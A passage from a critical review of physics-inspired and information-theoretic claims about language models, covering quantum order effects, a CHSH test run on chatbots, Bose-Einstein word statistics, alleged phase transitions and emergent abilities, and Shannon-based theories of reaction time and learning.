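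Thirty percent is more than the 22% in the poll, so the rule isn't quite right even here. This could be repaired by adding people with settled, matching opinions of both politicians, which would lower the disagreement. The equality would still hold, because Kang also proves that a mixture of groups satisfies it if each group does and their shares are the same in both orders.

Other polls are stronger evidence against the rule. In a 1996 Gallup poll, the proportion who thought many or almost all white people dislike black people rose from 42% when the question came first to 54% when it came second. For the question about black people disliking white people, it rose from 46% to 56%. Repetition pulls each second answer towards the rating of the other question, so it can't raise both. It also predicts that order effects grow with the gap between the two first-position ratings, but in the human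 data the correlation was only 0.04.

So people don't simply repeat themselves, but a model can satisfy the equality without any quantum probability. A failure wouldn't rule out all quantum models either. *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making* (2018) gives examples of a more general kind of quantum measurement that violates the equality. The equality tests the projection model specifically, and several mechanisms remain possible when the data satisfy it.

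Projection also has a consequence that looks less plausible. In the 45-degree example, someone who says yes to Clinton and then answers the Gore question has an even chance of saying no to Clinton a moment later. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer (2014), pointed out in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that for many questions people should repeat their earlier answer, and that standard quantum theory can't combine this with order effects. For *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) asked 325 people about one issue, then another, then the first again, using 12 sets of issues. They reported support for the quantum prediction that the intervening question makes the repeated answer uncertain. But almost any theory would lead us to expect some changes of mind, so how often people change their answers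 matters more than whether any do.

### A language model that is too sure of itself

Kang's main purpose was to apply the equality to language models. The pilot used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed, and five were new.

Kang read the probability of each of the two permitted answers directly from the model's next-token probabilities, whereas a pollster estimates probabilities by asking many people. For each possible first answer, Kang added that answer to the conversation, asked the second question, and read the probabilities again. Multiplying the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second answer given the first gives the probability of each pair of answers. For the 13 question pairs with answers labelled "A" and "B", Kang also swapped the labels and averaged the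 results.

Kang counts the equality as satisfied if the two orders differ by at most 0.02. By this criterion, 5 pairs satisfied it and 13 violated it. But for 17 of the 18 pairs the answers were nearly deterministic, or "saturated" in Kang's term, meaning that one answer had a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. When the model was told to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, 7 of the 8 pairs tested were still saturated.

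If every answer is certain, the probability of disagreement is either 0 or 1 in each order, and the equality can hold trivially, as it does for a model that answers no to everything. One of Kang's question pairs came close to this case. With the second question first, the model answered no to both. In the original order, it answered yes to both with probability 0.387 and no to both with probability 0.613. The ratings moved by 39 points, but the equality held because the answers to the two questions never differed in either order.

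The violations were also hard to interpret. For one pair, the difference in disagreement was −0.56 with one assignment of labels and +0.92 with the other. Four of the 13 labelled pairs passed with one assignment and failed with the other. The survey instruction changed the difference for another pair from −0.01, a pass, to −1.00, the most extreme value possible. These results show that the model is sensitive to order and wording, but they can't identify the mechanism behind its answers.

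The weak point was the measurement assumption that a model's next-token probabilities can stand for the spread of opinion in a population. Kang tested one small model in one answer format and draws no conclusion about others. Instruction training may have made the answers more decisive, but the pilot wasn't designed to test this. Sampling the same model repeatedly would not create a population either. A mixture of models or personas would be closer to one, but their violations of the equality could cancel out. If half the personas showed a difference of +0.2 and half −0.2, the average would satisfy the equality even though no persona did. A study therefore has to check the spread of the answers before interpreting the equality, and report the results for each model or persona along with the average.

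### A Bell test made of animal noises

In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini a test modelled on experiments with entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated more strongly than any classical account allows. They concluded that the code inside such models "is structurally quantum and not classical". They have since revised the paper.

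The test concerns the phrase "The Animal Acts". The model picks the best example from four sentences, which combine two animals with two sounds. There are two pairs of animals and two pairs of sounds, and so four tests. The first animal and the first sound in each pair count as +1, and the second ones as −1. E is the average product of the two values, so it equals the proportion of choices in the first and last columns of the table below minus the proportion in the middle two. These are ChatGPT's answers to a prompt that encouraged it to be imaginative:

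| Animals | Sounds | First animal, first sound | First animal, second sound | Second animal, first sound | Second animal, second sound | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, bear | Growls, whinnies | 0.062 | 0.481 | 0.420 | 0.037 | −0.802 |
| Horse, bear | Snorts, meows | 0.630 | 0.037 | 0.321 | 0.012 | 0.284 |
| Tiger, cat | Growls, whinnies | 0.617 | 0.000 | 0.383 | 0.000 | 0.234 |
| Tiger, cat | Snorts, meows | 0.148 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.815 | 0.926 |

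The CHSH value, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, is the sum of the last three E's minus the first. Here it is 0.284 + 0.234 + 0.926 − (−0.802), or about 2.25.

The classical limit is 2. Suppose a respondent has a fixed choice for each pair: a for horse or bear, a′ for tiger or cat, b for growls or whinnies and b′ for snorts or meows, each worth +1 or −1. The respondent's CHSH value is then

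a′b′ + a′b + ab′ − ab = a′(b′ + b) + a(b′ − b).

Since b and b′ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The total is always 2 or −2, so no average over such respondents can exceed 2. Entangled particles can reach 2√2, about 2.83. The largest value arithmetic allows is 4.

An experiment with 81 people, published by Aerts and Sozzo in 2011, produced a value of 2.42. ChatGPT's value was 3.09 with a more neutral prompt. Gemini's was 2.12 with the imaginative prompt and 4 with the neutral one. The first version of the paper also reported a value of 4, based on one answer per question from each of the two models.

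In the revised paper, the table and text don't match on ChatGPT's neutral-prompt results. For tiger or cat with growls or whinnies, the table has tigers growling in 0.778 of the choices and cats whinnying in 0.222. Both count as +1, so E is 1.000 and the CHSH value is 3.53. The text gives E as 0.556 and the CHSH value as 3.09. The text is probably right and the table's 0.222 is in the wrong column, because assigning it to growling cats gives exactly 0.556.

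The model's 81 sets of answers were also not independent, so the sample was effectively smaller than 81. To match the 81 people, Aerts and colleagues used each prompt eight times, asking for 10 sets of answers in each of the first seven replies and 11 in the eighth. They told the model to treat each set as if it were the first, but a language model writes each new answer with the earlier ones in its context.

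The main problem, which more repetitions wouldn't solve, is that knowing a few animal noises is enough to score 4. Someone who always picks the most natural sentence will say that the horse whinnies, the horse snorts, the tiger growls and the cat meows. The first gives −1 and the other three +1, so the score is 4. A program with these four sentences stored in a list would also score 4. In the conversation behind the original result, ChatGPT chose these same sentences and gave familiarity as its reason.

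The list exceeds the classical limit because its choice of animal depends on which sounds are offered. In the table above, ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat 62% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but only 15% when they were snorts and meows. Physicists rule out this kind of influence by separating the two measurements, and in quantum theory the choice of measurement on one particle never changes the overall results for the other. A criterion by Kujala and Dzhafarov, which Kang uses for question pairs, allows for such direct influence. In its form for CHSH tests, the excess over 2 has to be larger than the total shift in the averages. ChatGPT's excess was 0.25, and the average for the tiger question alone shifted by 0.94, so it does not meet the criterion.

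Sienicki (2026) raised related objections to the first version. The prompt contains the whole question, so the model's internal state can depend on both pairs at once, and calculating a CHSH value from prompts isn't a Bell test. A value of 4 is also above the quantum limit, so it can't indicate stronger entanglement in the usual sense. Sienicki also doubted the significance test for the human result, because the value came from pooled frequencies and it was unclear what counted as one observation.

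For a real Bell test, Sienicki proposed giving the two halves of the question to isolated copies of a model, with the pairs chosen at random. Two copies running on ordinary computers without communicating can't exceed the classical limit of 2 except by chance, whatever they have learned about language.

In the revised paper, Aerts and colleagues added the repeated trials and noted that the average over the two prompts, 2.67 for ChatGPT and 3.06 for Gemini, is consistent with the human results. They hold that the combined phrase has its own meaning, which does not reduce to separate choices of an animal and a sound. This is hard to deny, and Sienicki also accepts that the answers depend strongly on context, but the answers in the stored list do too.

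### A story as a gas of words

The second half of the paper treats a story as a gas. Bosons, a class of particles that includes photons, tend to gather in the same state. At equilibrium, the average number of them with energy E is

N(E) = 1 / (A e^(E/B) − 1),

where A and B are constants. This is the Bose–Einstein distribution. Classical particles follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which has the same form without the −1.

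Aerts and colleagues asked Gemini for a story about Winnie-the-Pooh and got one with 2,861 words, 822 of them different. They ranked the words by frequency and gave the word with rank i an energy of (i − 1)^d, so the most common word, "a", has zero energy and the rarest words have the most. They chose the formula's parameters A and B to match the story's total number of words and total energy, and set d at 0.8 because that gave the best fit.

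| Word | Rank | Uses in the story | Bose–Einstein | Maxwell–Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 132 | 185.4 | 23.2 |
| the | 2 | 98 | 103.4 | 22.7 |
| to | 3 | 87 | 77.8 | 22.3 |
| and | 4 | 58 | 63.6 | 22.0 |
| meaning | 54 | 9 | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| you're | 822 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The Bose–Einstein curve clearly fits the story's word counts better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann curve does. But it predicts 185 uses of the most common word, which appears 132 times. That 40% error is large for what Aerts and colleagues call "an almost complete fit", though the predicted and actual curves nearly coincide on their graphs.

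Sienicki's main objection is that nobody measured the energy. It is each word's frequency rank under another name, so common words have low energy by definition. Maxwell–Boltzmann then becomes a plain exponential curve, which linguists would never expect to fit word frequencies, so fitting them better than that curve does is little evidence that words behave like bosons.

Linguists have long used a better curve. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Benoit Mandelbrot improved the fit for the commonest words by adding a constant to the rank, and the more general formula, C/(rank + k)^s, is known as the Zipf–Mandelbrot law. Sienicki showed that the Bose–Einstein curve is nearly the same thing over much of its range. When E is small compared with B, e^(E/B) is about 1 + E/B, so

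N(E) ≈ 1 / [(A − 1) + (A/B)E].

If energy equals rank, this approximation is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law with s = 1. The printed figures for Gemini's story imply that A is about 1.005 and B about 236, and no energy exceeds 215. With these constants, the approximation predicts 9.3 uses of "meaning" and 1.1 of "you're", while the story has 9 and 1. For "you're", the rarest word, the approximation is closer to the actual count than the Bose–Einstein formula is.

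Sienicki recommended comparing the curve with Zipf–Mandelbrot and other standard candidates on held-out text, using statistical methods suited to counts. The revised paper discusses Zipf–Mandelbrot at some length and calls the Bose–Einstein fit superior, but its table for the story compares the fit only with Maxwell–Boltzmann. Aerts and colleagues argue that Mandelbrot's constant is a practical adjustment, whereas their formula explains the pattern. In their account, identical words are indistinguishable, as bosons are, and the flattening among the most common words is the beginning of condensation into the lowest energy level. Their curve fits worst among those words, where it is much steeper than the data.

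They also attribute the pattern to meaning, which they say binds the words of a coherent story together as coherence binds bosons. Their fit can't test this because it uses only the word counts. Putting all 2,861 words in random order would destroy the story without changing any number in the table.

The comparison with evolution has a similar weakness. Aerts and colleagues see human and artificial language converging on one structure, as the eyes of mammals and octopuses did. But those eyes evolved separately, whereas language models learned from human text and were trained partly to reproduce its word frequencies. Aerts and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the similarity unsurprising, but they think the similarity also points to a deeper common structure.

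They argue that the exponent d is a physical property of a story, not an adjustment to improve the fit. Setting d = 1 gives evenly spaced energy levels, like those of a particle on a spring, and d = 2 gives the levels of a particle in a box. (The first version had −2 for the box, an error that Sienicki noticed and the revision corrects.) The first story they analysed happened to work with d = 1, and they admit they might have given up if it had needed 0.8. They have since found that short stories usually need a value below 1 and novels a value above 1. If they could calculate d from a text's length before counting how often each word appears, d would no longer be a free parameter and the fit would be a much more serious test.

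## Whether language models undergo phase transitions

Aerts and colleagues compared a story's most common words to a gas starting to condense. Condensation is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour when outside conditions change gradually. Other researchers claim that language models undergo phase transitions as they grow or train, and some think this is why new abilities seem to appear suddenly.

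To describe a phase transition, physicists vary a control parameter, such as temperature, and measure an order parameter, which distinguishes the phases. For iron, the order parameter is magnetisation, which is zero above about 770°C and grows continuously from zero as the iron cools below that point. This is a second-order, or continuous, transition. At a first-order transition, such as the boiling of water, the order parameter (here density) jumps. A crossover is a change that may be fast but stays smooth throughout.

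### Why a true transition needs an infinite system

If N tiny magnets must all point the same way, up (+1) or down (−1), their average direction in an upward field of strength h, in suitable units, is tanh(Nh), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. In a field of 0.01, the average is 0.10 for ten magnets, 0.76 for a hundred and almost exactly 1 for a thousand. The curve gets steeper as N grows but stays smooth for every finite N. It jumps from −1 to 1 at zero field only in the limit of infinite N. Averages are also smooth for any other system in thermal equilibrium with a finite number of states, because they are ratios of finite sums of smooth terms.

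Simulations are finite, so researchers use finite-size scaling. They measure the order parameter at several sizes and check whether the curves sharpen as a transition requires. If we plot the magnets' direction against Nh instead of h, the curves for all sizes coincide, and this "collapse" is evidence of a transition in the limit of infinite size. Independent magnets would have an average of tanh(h) at every size, so adding more would not sharpen the curve. Measurements at a single size cannot distinguish the two cases, because the curve tanh(100h) could come from 100 magnets that move together or from independent magnets that are each a hundred times more sensitive.

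For language models, it isn't obvious what should count as the size of the system. It could be the number of parameters, the length of the text or the amount of training data. In the best-known claims, the number of parameters is already the control parameter, so the size that goes to infinity would have to be something else.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, counts 137 such abilities listed in that paper. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps in performance mostly came from how researchers scored the answers.

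Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the exact-match score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Per-token accuracy | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.90 |

From B to C, per-token accuracy rises by 0.15 and the exact-match score by 0.49. Model A gets half the tokens right but would probably answer no questions correctly on a test of 100, so a researcher might record the ability as absent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a steady rise in a hidden score can look like a sudden jump if a benchmark reports only how often that score passes a threshold.

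For a 1,000-token answer, even a per-token accuracy of 0.99 gives an exact-match score of 0.00004. The curve for exact-match scores can therefore become steeper as answers get longer, much as finite-size scaling would require, although nothing in the network has changed abruptly.

Exact match can still be the right measure, since someone who needs a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in an exact-match score need not reflect an abrupt change in the model, but they didn't rule out such changes.

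Later studies found that some jumps remain when the measure changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a 2024 study by Du and colleagues, which found that performance on certain tasks improves only once a model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) falls below a threshold, even when performance is measured continuously. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that training the same network from different random starting points can produce two separate groups, one that has learned the task and one that has not. The average over all runs may then rise gradually with size even though almost no individual network is partway to learning the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, in the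 loss on single examples and in internal representations.

A real jump in ability may still not be a phase transition. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result refutes the idea that every new ability is an artefact of scoring. But layers come in whole numbers, so the minimum is a simple threshold that involves no limit of infinite size.

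### A jump during the training of a small model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (November 2025), Hong and Hong looked for a transition over training time. They trained a network with 3.6 million parameters, from five random starting points, to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. At each checkpoint they generated text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

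Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different wrong words peaked and then fell sharply, but the training loss showed no abrupt change.

Hong and Hong also split the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and wrong words in each, and divided the variance of each type of count by its mean. This ratio, the index of dispersion, is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events. It fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 to about 1 for wrong words. They interpreted this swap as a change from random to regular word use.

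But a Poisson distribution is the wrong baseline for a window with a fixed number of words. If each word is independently correct with probability p, the number of correct words follows a binomial distribution, whose index of dispersion is 1 − p. The index for wrong words is p. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the index for wrong words does the reverse. The swap would therefore occur even without any regular arrangement of the words. A temporary increase in errors would also bring the index for correct words back towards 1, as happened around epoch 240.

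Hong and Hong say that continuous measures protect them from the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues. The measures are continuous, but they all depend on whether a word is correct, which requires every letter to be right. If that criticism holds, we would expect a smooth loss combined with a jump in correct words. The five repetitions make it unlikely that the result is an accident of one starting point. Hong and Hong did not vary the size of the network, the text or the method of generating words, and they leave finite-size scaling to future work.

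### A phase diagram for language models

Song and Cao, who had earlier tested models for detailed balance, took part in a more ambitious study in November 2026. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, ran 96 long documents through 8 trained models from five families. They also made 156 untrained runs, in which they replaced the weights inside the models' layers with random numbers. At each layer they calculated two quantities from the vectors of a document's tokens:

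u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

d = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here δ is the difference between the document's average vector and that of the other documents, C is the covariance matrix of the vectors within the document, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When u is high, the document is easy to recognise from a single token. The effective number of directions in which the vectors vary is d. If the variances in two directions are 4 and 4, d is 2, and if they are 9 and 1, d is about 1.2.

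Each document traces a path through the plane of u and d as it passes from layer to layer. The trained models' paths all settled near u = 1.08 and d = 117, typically within a factor of about 1.2. Most untrained runs drifted away, towards a region where a document's vectors nearly coincide or one where they resemble noise. Song and colleagues call the central region the working phase and the rest the drifting phase.

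They drew the boundary by labelling points from the deeper layers of trained models as "working" and points from untrained runs as "drifting", then classifying each location by its nearest 2,000 points. These trained models therefore fall in the working phase largely by definition. The tight clustering of models from different developers is a more informative result because the labelling doesn't guarantee it.

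To find a transition, they examined 19 checkpoints from one training run of another model, Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of the model's points in the working phase rose from almost none to the vast majority. Over the same steps, the tendency of each layer to continue the previous layer's movement fell from about 0.5 to nearly zero.

The run has no saved checkpoint between those two steps, so the change could have taken up to 256 steps. The share of points inside a region is another threshold measure, and it will rise suddenly when a compact cloud of points crosses the boundary at a steady pace. The fall in the tendency to keep moving is better evidence, because that quantity has no threshold. But the contraction rate, whose sign Song and colleagues use to distinguish the phases, became positive without a jump. Before any training, 89% of the points already lay in the working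 phase. Song and colleagues assign this untrained checkpoint to the drifting phase because its path was still moving in a constant direction and only happened to be passing through the working phase.

Song and colleagues checked that the difference between trained and untrained networks did not depend on one architecture, one half of the documents or the details of the analysis. They did not test whether the change in Pythia gets sharper in larger systems, so a fast crossover would explain the data as well as a phase transition would. To distinguish the two, someone would have to train models of several sizes and save them much more often.

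### A transition derived from equations

The strongest case concerns a much smaller system, a network with one attention layer that learns to copy the previous token (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, *Phase Transitions in Attention*, June 2026). This operation is the first half of an induction head, a circuit that language models use to continue patterns in their context. Induction heads tend to appear abruptly in training.

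Their control parameter is the number of training sequences. Their order parameter measures how much attention concentrates on the previous token instead of spreading evenly over the text. In the limit of a very wide network and long sequences, they derived a function of the order parameter whose lowest point gives the most probable attention pattern. With standard softmax attention, the function has two low points. In their main example, the lowest point switches from one to the other at about 300 training sequences and the order parameter jumps, which makes this a first-order transition. With linear attention, a simplified version, they predicted a second-order transition followed by a crossover.

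Lavie and colleagues then trained networks with different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, and the jump occurred close to where the theory predicted. For softmax attention, the amount of data required grows roughly as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length. Going from 25 to 50 tokens should therefore nearly triple it, a prediction that could not have come from fitting a smooth curve to one network afterwards.

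The result holds for one layer on an artificial task, in an idealised limit. Lavie and colleagues leave the full two-layer induction head to later work, so they have explained only a jump that resembles the one in language models.

### The dispute over the Random Language Model

The physicist Eric De Giuli proposed the Random Language Model in 2019 as a theory of language in general. It generates sentences with a random grammar of hidden symbols, comparable to "noun phrase" or "verb phrase". Each rule replaces one symbol with two, with a probability set by the rule's weight. The logarithms of the weights are random, with variance 1/(2ε). When ε is large, all rules are about equally likely and the output is babble, but as ε shrinks, a few become much likelier than the rest. In De Giuli's simulations, the randomness of the text fell steeply once ε dropped below a certain value, which suggested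 a phase transition like a child's passage from babbling to grammatical speech.

Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, showed that De Giuli's order parameter can be written as

Q(A→BC) = N² π(A) [M(A→BC) − 1/N²],

where π(A) is the share of symbols that are A. The distribution of the rule probabilities changes smoothly with ε, so Q can change abruptly only if π does. For a tree that keeps branching forever, π depends on how often each symbol leads to each other one. Suppose there are two symbols, A turns into B 20% of the time, and B into A 30% of the time. The share of A is then 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3), or 60%. This formula has no break while both probabilities are above zero, and Nakaishi and Hukushima proved the same for any finite N. Since the calculation already assumes infinitely long text, a larger simulation could not reveal a hidden transition.

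They also used the Binder parameter to examine how the results change with N, the number of symbols. This parameter describes the shape of an order parameter's distribution and is zero for a bell curve. Its graph had a dip that deepened as N grew, but the dip also moved towards ε = 0. They doubted that the case of infinitely many symbols would mean much for language, since linguists usually stress that speakers make infinite use of finite means.

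De Giuli answered in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (June 2026) by letting N grow and ε shrink together, with x = ε ln N held constant. The transition then occurs at x = 1/8. Each symbol has N² possible rules, with weights proportional to e^X, where X is a normal variable with variance 1/(2ε). The theoretical average of e^X comes mostly from values of X near 1/(2ε), while the largest of N² draws is about √(2 ln N/ε). A few rules dominate the sum of the weights if the largest draw falls short of 1/(2ε), which happens when x is below 1/8.

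The critical ε is about 0.054 for 10 symbols, 0.029 for 80, and still 0.009 for a million. Because it depends on the logarithm of the number of symbols, N, simulations approach the limit very slowly, which helps explain why their results looked ambiguous.

The two sides are therefore both right, but about different limits. With a finite number of symbols there is only a smooth crossover, and De Giuli's transition appears when the grammar becomes infinitely large and its rules infinitely uneven. The new theory relies on an approximation, which De Giuli compared with simulations, rather than a rigorous proof. It also derives well-known regularities in word frequencies, but a real language with a finite grammar would still have only a crossover.

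In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026), Toji, Takahashi and colleagues simulated sentences of 16 to 4,096 symbols, using a grammar in which a symbol's changes depend on its neighbours. The order parameter's fluctuations grew with sentence length near a temperature of 0.24, and the curves for different lengths collapsed onto one another after the researchers adjusted three numbers. They identify a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which correlations follow a power law at every temperature below the critical one. *Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition in a context-sensitive random language model* (2024) reports the same kind of transition for long-range interactions.

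This is proper finite-size evidence, although the formula behind the collapse suits ordinary continuous transitions better than this kind. Toji and colleagues go too far in concluding that the transition comes from "the intrinsic nature of language", because they took the rule for changing symbols from the Potts model, a standard model of magnets. *Statistical properties of probabilistic context-sensitive grammars* (2024) reports no transition in the Binder parameter for a different context-sensitive grammar, though other kinds of transition remain possible.

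### Testing power laws

Researchers also look for transitions by searching for power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. At a critical point, correlations usually fall off with distance r as r^(−α), whereas away from it they typically fall off exponentially. A power law gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and for a long time many researchers accepted a roughly straight line as proof of a power law.

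Clauset, Shalizi and Newman explained in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009) why this is unreliable, and set out a better procedure for distributions such as city sizes. The researcher first estimates the smallest value x_min above which the power law might hold, then calculates the exponent from the n values above it:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min).

For the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, with x_min = 1, the fitted exponent α is about 1.96. The researcher then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law and measures how far each one deviates from its own fit. If the real data deviate from their fit more than nearly all the artificial sets do from theirs, the researcher rejects the power law. Otherwise, the researcher compares it with alternatives such as the exponential and the lognormal, which may fit the data equally well or better.

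Even a well-supported power law need not come from a critical point. In English, the information that one word carries about another falls off roughly as a power of the distance between them. This raises the question of whether language models produce natural text because their sampling temperature is near a critical value. Sampling at temperature T changes each token's probability from p to a value proportional to p^(1/T), so raising T makes unlikely tokens more likely.

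In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (October 2026) tested this idea on an artificial language with a known grammar. The main experiment started with one symbol and split every symbol in two, ten times over, to produce a tree with 1,024 tokens at the bottom. They could calculate the exact probability of every next token, so training error could not affect the result. At every temperature they tried, the mutual information between tokens fell off with distance approximately as a power law. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, and no critical temperature appeared.

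Two tokens at distance r typically have a common ancestor about log₂ r levels up the tree, so the path between them has about 2 log₂ r steps. If each step multiplies the correlation by 0.8, doubling r adds two steps and multiplies the correlation by 0.64. The mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so it falls to 41% of its previous value each time r doubles. It therefore follows a power law in r with an exponent of about 1.29, even though the correlation decays exponentially with the number of steps.

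Kühn and Rosenow found that a power law fit with less error than an exponential curve at every temperature. But at high temperatures they had as few as three usable levels to fit, which makes it hard to tell the two curves apart. Their tree calculation is also exact only for a simplified language with two symbols. They do not rule out critical temperatures in trained models, where other researchers have reported signs of them. Their result does mean that a power law in a model's text is weak evidence of a critical temperature, because hierarchical structure can produce a power law at any temperature.

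### Whether free energy is only a metaphor

In May 2026, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, used thermodynamics to ask whether later training gives a model new abilities or only brings out existing ones. Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned to predict text, either with examples to imitate or with rewards. Let p₀(y) be the original probability of an answer y, and q(y) its probability afterwards. Li and Liu describe post-training as minimising

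F = average of E(y) + β KL[q ‖ p₀],

where the average is over q. The energy E is low for desirable answers, and the Kullback–Leibler term penalises departures from the original model. Friston's free energy has the same form when β is 1. The best q is proportional to p₀(y) e^(−E(y)/β), which is Boltzmann's formula from physics with p₀ as the starting point. For training with rewards, E is minus the reward.

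Suppose the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then gives a success rate of 2.7% for β = 1, 60% for β = 0.2 and 99.6% for β = 0.1. Tests before and after training might suggest a new ability, but the original model already had a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Li and Liu call this elicitation. They call it creation when training, for example through search or new information, lets the model reach answers it could not practically have produced before.

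They anticipate the objection that "the physics language is only metaphor" and reply that the objective has the form of a free energy and its solution is a Boltzmann distribution. They do not assume that training reaches thermal equilibrium or that every jump in performance is a phase transition. They say that terms such as "basins" and "barriers" are shorthand for which answers a model can reach with limited effort.

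The reply works for training with rewards, because the formula follows from the objective and has consequences anyone can calculate. But the formula was already known, and it could be stated in terms of probability, without energy. It has much less content for training on examples, because Li and Liu choose the energy so that the solution equals the distribution of the examples, and they could do that for nearly any set of examples.

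The barriers remain a metaphor, because a barrier in physics lies on the path between two states, and this formula contains no paths, only the probabilities and energies of complete answers. Li and Liu acknowledge that the formula becomes unreliable when a model has to get through many unlikely steps, and that there is no unique measure of what a model can reach. The equation therefore does not help in the cases that matter most for deciding whether training has created an ability.

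The non-metaphorical part of Li and Liu's account could be tested, though they report no experiments. Researchers could estimate a model's success rates on many problems from thousands of attempts, train it with a known reward and a known β, and compare the new success rates with those the formula predicts. If a success rate rose from 1% to 95% where the formula allowed at most 60%, reweighting towards the reward could not be the whole explanation.

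## Information theories of learning and consciousness, re-tested

The Kullback–Leibler term in Li and Liu's formula comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 for engineers designing telephone systems and similar equipment. Researchers have since used Shannon's measures to explain how fast people react, how neural networks learn and what makes a brain conscious.

The basic measure is entropy, the average surprisal of the possible outcomes. Each side of a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, so a toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report reduces our uncertainty from 1 bit to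 0.47, so it carries 0.53 bits about the coin. A friend who always lied would give us a full bit, because we could reverse every report.

### Reaction times and Shannon's warning

Psychologists took up information theory quickly. A database search reported in *Information Processing* found no psychology articles that mentioned it before 1950, and 153 from 1950 to 1956.

Their best-known result was the Hick–Hyman law. William Hick found that the time people take to respond to one of M equally likely signals is proportional to log(M + 1). *Information Theory and Cognition* explains that the extra 1 stands for the possibility that no signal comes. For 1, 3 and 7 signals, the logarithms to base 2 are 1, 2 and 3, so each step adds the same delay. Ray Hyman then made some signals rarer than others and found that response times rose linearly with surprisal. People seemed to transmit information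 at a constant rate.

In his 1956 essay "The Bandwagon", which Noll (2016) quotes in *Claude E. Shannon*, Shannon warned that information theory had "certainly been sold, if not oversold", and that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology.

By 2003 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who had attended early seminars on information theory at MIT, could find little of it left in psychology beyond the word "bit". Part of the reason, according to Donald Laming, is that Shannon defined a channel's capacity for long strings of signals that the sender encodes together, whereas people in a reaction-time experiment respond to one signal at a time. Laming had published a book on the information theory of reaction times in 1968, and later wrote that the idea did not work.

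Luce thought a more important problem was that Shannon's measures ignore what the signals are. Ten equally likely tones have an entropy of 3.32 bits whether they are almost identical or very different. But people's judgement of a tone's loudness depends strongly on the previous tone if the two are similar, and hardly at all if they are far apart. Luce saw more use for probability theory when there are only two alternatives, such as whether a faint signal is present, because then there is little structure to ignore. The general idea that the mind processes information with limited capacity survived, but without Shannon's equations.

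In *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, Christie, Johnson and Schrater (2023) answered Laming's objection with a simulation. Each signal makes one simulated neuron fire faster than the background noise. An observer counts the spikes, updates the probability of each signal, and responds once the remaining entropy falls to 0.5 bits. The response time grew with the logarithm of the number of signals even though the simulation sent them one at a time, so the law does not require long encoded strings.

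This result is weaker than it may sound, because Christie and colleagues searched for parameter values that fitted human data and aimed only for a qualitative resemblance. Luce's objection about similarity also still stands, because they gave each signal its own neuron in these simulations, so swapping any two signals would change nothing.

### Fitting and compressing in neural networks

The information bottleneck theory applies mutual information to the layers of a neural network. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T a layer's activations. An ideal layer would keep what it needs to predict the label and discard the rest, which means minimising

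I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where I is mutual information and β sets how much information about the label is worth. To name ten equally common handwritten digits, for example, a layer needs only 3.32 bits, and can discard the slant and thickness of the strokes.

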